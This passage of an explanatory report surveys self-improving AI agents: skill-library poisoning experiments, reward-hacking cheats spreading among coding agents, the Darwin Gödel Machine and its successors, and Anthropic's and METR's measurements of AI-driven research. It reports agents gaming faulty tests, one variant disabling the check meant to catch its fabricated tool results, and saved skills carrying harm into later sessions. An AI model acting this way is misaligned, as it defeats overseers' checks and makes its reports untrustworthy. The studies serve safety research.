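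Mao and colleagues built 525 tasks, in 25 episodes of 21. Each episode has three malicious tasks followed by three related harmless ones, repeats this pattern twice more, and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. The agent updates its skill library after each group of three except the last. Everything else, including files and conversations, disappears between tasks, so only the library can carry harm forward.

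The experiment tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. Each agent used five published methods for writing skills, and Hermes also used its own, which makes 21 combinations. The experiment recorded separately whether an agent saved an unsafe skill, loaded it for a later task in a new session, and did harm by following it. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 loaded one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. A second AI judge found harm in 14.

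On average, 13.1% of the tasks in the new session ended in harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the malicious tasks. Shao and colleagues found that agents also went wrong after ordinary experience, but their tests involved harmful requests, jobs with hidden security risks, or feedback that rewarded the wrong behavior. Mao and colleagues' control used only tasks designed to be harmless, which may explain the different results.

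The amount of harm depended heavily on the method for writing skills. With EvoSkill, each agent did harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks. EvoSkill writes skills to correct failures, and this experiment counted refusing a malicious request as a failure, so it was partly learning not to refuse. That can't be the whole explanation, because another method, SkillOpt, also learned from scores that counted completed malicious requests as successes, yet the main judge found no new-session harm from it on any agent.

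A developer who checked only how well the agents did harmless tasks could easily miss the problem. Learning raised the share of harmless tasks completed in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also raised harm on the malicious tasks in 17. Reading the skills might not reveal the problem either. An AI judge rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and most combinations averaged around 4 out of 5.

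A few malicious tasks are enough to increase harm in a new session. In a separate test of two combinations, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after the first three and 41.3% after all nine. Even the rate with no malicious tasks is well above those in the main experiment, so the early jump is more informative than the exact numbers.

### Checking skills when they are written and reused

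Mao and colleagues' remedy is SafeEvolve. When an agent writes a skill, a critic model reads it along with its history, marks unsafe passages and gives it a risk score. A second model can delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. When a later task needs a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk. If the task ends in harm, SafeEvolve counts this against every skill the agent loaded, and it removes any skill with too much counted against it from the library.

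They tested it on OpenClaw with two methods for writing skills. These are the average results in the new session:

| Protection | Loaded an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw, an existing security tool | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agents completed less of their work because some of the deleted passages had been useful. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss by accepting a repaired skill only if it still works well on a few harmless tasks.

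Each row covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve's 4.0% is six harmful outcomes and SecureClaw's 4.7% is seven. SecureClaw prevented about as much harm as SafeEvolve and let the agents finish more work. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that agents loaded far fewer unsafe skills, which matters if those skills could later reach an agent without protection.

All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Even with no skill library, it carried out 44% to 65% of the malicious tasks, depending on the agent. A model that refused more of them would have fewer unsafe successes to save. The researchers also planted the malicious tasks, which made up half of what the agents learned from. That share is surely far higher than in ordinary office work. The AI judges are less of a worry, because three people labeled 450 of the runs and the two judges agreed with the majority 93.3% and 93.6% of the time, about as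 often as the people agreed with one another.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams also learn from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

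In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table combines results from three of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

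The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Rejected cheats stayed in the record, so other agents could still see code that passed. Copying was much more common when a cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when an added line explained that an audit had reversed the decision.

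Not every model behaved like this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also tested whether the habit lasted by giving agents that had seen an accepted cheat a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Mao and colleagues' skill files carried harm into new sessions more readily, perhaps because they gave the agent an unsafe procedure to follow.

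The largest experiment placed agents in 12 networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating had spread without becoming a general habit.

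Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so it is unclear how often this would start in real teams. But it can start without a planted cheat. When a team's instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

An honest teammate's warning worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams of agents, 20% cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The experiments don't show whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

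## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that saves skills adds files to its harness without changing the rest. Some agents can also rewrite the rest, including their tools, instructions and the code that controls them. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers built in 2025 and named partly after a theoretical design from 2003.

### A program that needs a proof

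Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function. Typically, the utility is the total reward $r$ that the program can expect between now (time $t$) and the end of its life (time $T$):

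$$u=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The searcher works through pairs of possible rewrites and proofs. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now gives a higher $u$ than leaving the code as it is, the program makes the rewrite. The rewrite may even replace the proof searcher.

This condition is stricter than it looks because leaving the code as it is means continuing to search, so the value of not switching includes any better rewrite the program might find later. If the expected score were 100 points for switching now and 120 for searching another hour, the program wouldn't switch. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that meets the condition is the best available, given the axioms and the program's resources.

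He also described the machine's limits. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it can't prove, so the machine can't make some good rewrites because it can't prove they would help. It also can't make those whose proofs need more time or memory than it has.

A more basic practical obstacle for modern AI is that nobody can write axioms that predict how billions of weights will respond. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model was trained and what tasks it gets, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that people judge learning systems in general by noisy measurements, which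 can support a statistical conclusion but not a proof.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first holds a single simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. All the agents run on existing language models whose weights never change. Each round goes like this:

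1. **Choose a parent.** A program picks an agent from the archive, favoring those that score well and have few working descendants.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. **Test the new agent.** It attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get a longer test.
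5. **Store it.** Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is its score and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no such children and 0.1 if it has four. One that solves only 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the program sometimes picks weak agents too.

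The tests measure programming because rewriting an agent is a programming task. An agent that gets better at the tests should also get better at making the next change to its own code, which would make the process recursive.

### Results, costs and comparisons

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It rose more, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. Because the best agent was chosen for its score on those 50 tasks, that score would normally overestimate its ability somewhat.

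A human engineer might have made many of the same changes. The first agent could only overwrite whole files, while later ones could replace a single passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. On SWE-bench, the final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the system:

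| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows how much the recursion added. When the first agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so only 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain depended on improved agents doing the rewriting. The improved agents do seem to have been better at rewriting, since 51.3% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change.

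The archive mattered more, because without it one bad change hampered everything that followed. The archive let the system recover from such changes, and the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their own parents.

A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so some of the full system's advantage may have come from spending more.

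To see whether the gains depended on the model used in the search, the researchers ran the first and best agents on other models:

| Benchmark | Model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
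| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements carry over to other models holds for SWE-bench, but on Polyglot the other models gained only about one point. Perhaps the Polyglot search mostly found ways to work around weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share. The agent from the SWE-bench search also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9%, but the agent from the Polyglot search scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

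### Changes that only look like improvements

A test is easier to game than a proof. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and made up the results. An automatic check looked for this in each agent's logs. One variant got a perfect score without correcting the fault, by changing its logging so that the check no longer worked, although it had been told not to.

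The researchers found the trick in the variant's changes to its own code, which the archive stores for every agent. They had hidden the checking code from the agents because this kind of gaming was more common when agents could see it. Another variant made real progress but scored only 1.67 out of 2, so a system that kept only the top scorer would have kept the variant that cheated.

A change can also pass a test by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studied agents that replace their harness whenever a new version scores higher on a set of test tasks. Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 45.59% of accepted changes made the agent worse.

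Their alternative, TRUST, compares the old and new versions one task at a time and keeps a running measure of evidence, $M$, which starts at 1. In its simplest form,

$$M=\prod_i (1+\eta D_i)$$

where $D_i$ is 1 if only the new version solves task $i$, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The number $\eta$ controls how much each task counts. If $\eta$ is 0.5, each win multiplies $M$ by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Suppose TRUST requires $M$ to reach 20. Eight wins in a row would be enough, but a version that is no better than the old one has at most a one in 20 chance of ever getting there.

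TRUST adjusts the threshold each round to limit the expected share of harmful changes among those it accepts. In the experiments, this share fell to 2.78%, and the agents ended with higher scores than under earlier statistical methods. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing the same test tasks inflates the scores. The guarantee also doesn't protect against gaming, since a variant that disables its check can win on every task.

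### Hyperagents: improving the way improvements happen

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the step that proposed improvements. People had written the instructions for that step, which were specific to programming. The system also depended on its tests measuring the same skill it needed to rewrite its code. If the tests measured poetry, an agent that got better at poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting code.

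In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed step. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the job, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both itself and the task agent. The meta agent starts with only an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as before.

In programming, this did about as well as the earlier system. The researchers then tried it on two other tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot task, the agents practiced on rewards for walking but were tested on getting the robot's body as high as possible, which requires jumping. The table shows median test scores over five runs.

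| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with instructions people adapted to the job | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The first agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people adapted could be due to chance, but they at least matched it without anyone rewriting the instructions.

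A further experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. The researchers gave hyperagents from these runs an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. This time they kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to improve the task agent.

| Part carried over from earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
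| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is stronger evidence of recursion than the 11 points on SWE-bench, because the experiment isolates the part that makes the improvements and tests it on a new job. But the graders started at zero because of a formatting problem, and an inexperienced meta agent usually failed to get past it. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Experience clearly helped at the start, but it may not have raised their final scores.

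The meta agents had built tools for their own work, such as a program that tracked scores and a memory for notes. According to the notes from one run, version 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many, while version 66 accepted 94% and was only 52% accurate. The meta agent then wrote explicit grounds for rejecting a paper.

Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". They ran all the code in isolated containers and published the logs, but they expect such safeguards to become strained, or even unworkable, as these systems grow more capable. A run of 100 rounds already uses about 33 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the rewriting alone, so it's unlikely that anyone will read all the published logs.

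### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: changing the evaluator

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of the several systems that build on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks parents. It rates each agent by the combined success rate of that agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

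These systems kept a fixed evaluator. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator change too. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Their archive holds AI evaluators alongside the agents that do the work, and a meta agent can rewrite both. The search runs in periods called epochs:

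1. During an epoch, one AI evaluator stays fixed and judges all the work.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over if it does better on those examples than the current evaluator.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, since old and new scores aren't comparable.

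The system compares cautious estimates of evaluators' success rates to avoid promoting an evaluator that got lucky. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, it uses the 5th percentile of a Beta$(1+S,\,1+F)$ distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. An evaluator that is right 9 times out of 10 scores about 0.64, while one that is right 80 times out of 100 scores more than 0.70 and ranks higher.

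The researchers tested this with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Each agent's score depended on the benchmark's own tests and on the judgments of an AI code reviewer that changed between epochs. They ran the search with the model at low reasoning effort, then tested the best harness at higher effort on tasks that weren't used in the search.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Search with a fixed evaluator | Search with a changing evaluator |
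|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At first, the two searches found agents of similar quality with the same amount of computing. The search with the fixed evaluator then found nothing better, while the other kept finding better agents. But the advantage over the standard harness shrank from 13.3 points at low reasoning effort to 2.7 at high effort, which suggests that a better harness matters less when the model reasons for longer.

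A changing evaluator is more useful for jobs with no automatic test, such as writing research papers. Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers judge papers by different AI writers. On average, the reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the new system's best writer, compared with 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator search. One reviewer came from the new system, but the other three also preferred that system's papers.

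It is less clear that the papers were good. One AI reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%, and no human reviewers saw them. The fixed-evaluator search had also produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The researchers corrected this by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but nobody checked whether the AI papers were about as good as the human ones, so similar rates may not be right.

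### A-Evolve-Training: retraining a model without people

Each of these systems changes only the harness. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon built A-Evolve-Training, which changes the model's weights. The system ran the post-training (the later stages of training) of a 30-billion-weight model without people, and the team entered that model in a public NVIDIA contest based on logic puzzles.

In each round, eight AI agents started from the same model and the same code, which people had written and checked. One agent repeated the original training recipe to show how much scores vary by chance. Each of the others tried a different kind of change, launched its own training runs and fixed its own errors. Another agent summarized the results, and a meta agent rewrote the plan for the next round. The researchers had first tried a team of specialists that passed work to one another, but mistakes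 and random variation built up from one step to the next.

The system tracked two scores: its own internal test and the contest's public leaderboard.

| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest. Its internal score on them had stayed around 0.65, and the agents raised it to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely changed. Another trial gave the puzzles less weight in training, which lowered the internal score on them but not the leaderboard score. The meta agent concluded that the puzzles weren't limiting the model's leaderboard score. It told the next round's agents to distrust internal gains that didn't also show up on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard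 score rose again, to just short of the best human entry.

Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, since the system changed what it counted as evidence. But people had given the meta agent rules it couldn't edit, which told it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. It still worked out on its own what caused the gap and what to do about it. Judged only by the internal test, round 3 would have looked like its best work.

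The result comes from one run on one model and one contest. The leaderboard also guided the search, so 0.86 may slightly overstate how well the model would do on new puzzles. Shi and colleagues have since run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human entries to compare the results with.

### How recursive are these systems?

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine | A-Evolve-Training |
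|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task? | People | People | People | People, through the contest |
| Who defined success? | People, through benchmarks | People, through benchmarks and past human decisions | AI evaluators that people's labels keep in check, plus benchmarks | People, through the leaderboard |
| What did the system keep, and where? | Agents' code, in an archive | Agents' code, including the meta agent, in an archive | Agents' and evaluators' code, in an archive | A search plan in text, and the trained model's weights |
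| Who reviewed it? | Automatic tests, then researchers | Automatic tests, then researchers | Automatic tests, then researchers | Nobody during the run |

If "recursive" means that each version is better at producing the next, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents qualify, at least for part of a run. None of the four systems comes close to the full form, in which an AI builds its successor without people. Three of them never change the underlying model. The fourth, A-Evolve-Training, retrains a model, but every round began from the same starting point, so only the search plan improved from one round to the next.

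All four systems count as bounded under the definition in Chen and colleagues' survey, because each is judged by an outside standard that it can't change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closest to falling outside that definition because its AI evaluators can change. But the examples used to choose which evaluator takes over, the scoring, and the program that runs the search are all fixed.

Zhang and colleagues chose some of these limits, keeping the evaluator out of the hyperagents' reach partly to prevent gaming. They also tried letting hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, the agents reinvented a well-known type of formula that balances strong candidates against rarely tried ones. With the agents' rules, the average test score on papers and robot rewards was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the rule that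 people had designed, although these differences could be due to chance.

The gains have leveled off so far. Hyperagents stop improving within a few hundred rounds, and A-Evolve-Training's leaderboard gains fell from two points a round to one. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. They suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluators may cause the plateau. The DeepSWE experiment fits this explanation, since the search kept improving when its evaluator changed.

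However, leveling off is hard to interpret on tests like these because scores can't go above 100%. Progress has to slow near the top even if the system is getting better at improving itself. It would be more informative to measure the meta agent's skill directly, as in the grading experiment, and see whether it keeps rising over many rounds.

The agents' biggest limit may be that their underlying model stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that agents could eventually rewrite the code that trains their own model, but it leaves this out because it needs so much computing. AI companies can afford that computing, and their models already do part of the work.

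## Anthropic: a company whose models help build their successors

Anthropic has disclosed more than any other AI company about how its models help build new ones. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* gave figures for how much of the company's work Claude models do. The company published more measurements in September, and from August to October it let an outside group examine its internal data.

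Anthropic divides model development into engineering (which includes writing code and overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results). It says that people still supply the goal in engineering but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse than them at choosing goals.

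### Code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because the software that traces merged lines to their author misses some of Claude's, and the other lines include automatically generated files that no person wrote. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

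But the share of lines Claude writes doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. If an engineer describes a function in detail and Claude writes it, every line counts as Claude's. The lines people still write may also be the hardest.

The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It climbed faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. Anthropic says eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A long program counts for more than a short one that does the same job.

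Some of the extra code is for work that people would never have got around to. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job, so the estimate doesn't mean it saved four years of work.

Anthropic measures how often Claude's coding work succeeds by having another Claude model read the session records. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours it found the debugging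 setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days.

The trend is probably real, but the measure has two weaknesses. A Claude judge may overlook the same mistakes as the Claude agent it judges. And people correct an agent less often when they trust it more, whether or not the trust is justified.

### What employees report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

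Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and say how long people spent answering it. The post argued that if Anthropic didn't consider the survey very meaningful, it should say so or leave such surveys out of its reports.

A survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do, shows how much the wording of a question matters. Respondents said AI tools had made them three times as fast, at the median, but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. A researcher who runs three times as many experiments creates three times the value only if the extra experiments are as worthwhile as the original ones. Asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March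 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even these smaller estimates.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier company survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, provided little evidence about the level of risk because it had too few respondents, offered answer options that were too coarse, and was poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the company that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

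The March poll was probably better than that survey, but it too asked people to imagine doing their work without AI. After a year of handing most of their programming to Claude, they may not remember well how long it used to take.

### Tests of research ability

Anthropic gives each model it releases a small test of research engineering. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

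Anthropic explains in a footnote that the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so the useful comparison is between models, or between a model and a person, on the same code. The result doesn't mean that Anthropic is training its models 52 times faster. The test also has a fixed goal and an automatic check, the conditions under which self-improving systems have done best.

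In a second test, Anthropic compared models' judgment with that of researchers. It found 129 moments in records of real research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

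These percentages would be misleading on their own, because Anthropic had picked moments when the person went wrong, and almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of being better than a mistake. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions overall only if the researchers went wrong more than two thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress, since both models faced the same moments.

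The "shadow evaluations" of August 2026 compared people and models on whole research questions. Researchers with unpublished papers judged AI attempts at the questions they had studied themselves. The models couldn't have learned the answers from the unpublished papers, and the judges knew the problems well. But the judges might have favored approaches like their own. They had also picked the questions, so the evaluations couldn't test whether a model would have come up with a question worth studying.

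### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report the share of their AI research and development that AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. It also gave Anthropic's own figures.

The most widely reported figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026), this means that Claude can complete most of the tasks involved from start to finish on high-level instructions, while people mainly supervise. Earlier in the year it had led almost none of the work. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

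"Leads" is a misleading word here, because a person who leads a research project usually decides what the project is, while Claude can "lead" a task that somebody else assigned. The warehouse robot described earlier would lead its deliveries in this sense, because the engineers tell it which parcel to bring and it carries out the delivery itself. Leading 26% of the work also doesn't mean producing 26% of the progress, since a few decisions about what to try can matter more than hundreds of well-executed tasks.

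Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. This number is a good measure of how much activity people have to oversee but a poor measure of output, because one employee can start a hundred agents on the same problem and use the work of only one.

### How long a task a model can complete

METR's best-known measure allows a comparison across companies. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, the curve has the form

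$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks.

The newsletter Understanding AI and Anthropic give these estimates:

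| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

An increase from 1.5 to 12 hours in one year is three doublings, or one every four months. Anthropic says the earlier trend was one doubling every seven months.

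A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of 12-hour jobs, so a manager can't rely on it for every job of that length. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at an 80% success standard. The more serious problem is that the longest horizons in the table are hard to measure. METR described Mythos Preview as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and a 16-hour horizon is hard to tell from a 60-hour one if the test has few tasks that long. Seven months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

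### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether Claude's help makes Anthropic's models improve faster. The company could write eight times as much code and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. METR investigated this question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of the terms of METR's work at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,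 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public evidence is an index of test scores. A single test is no use for tracking progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, using a method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In outline, it assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability $C$ and the test's difficulty $D$:

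$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all the scores at once. A model doesn't have to take every test, as long as the tests overlap enough.

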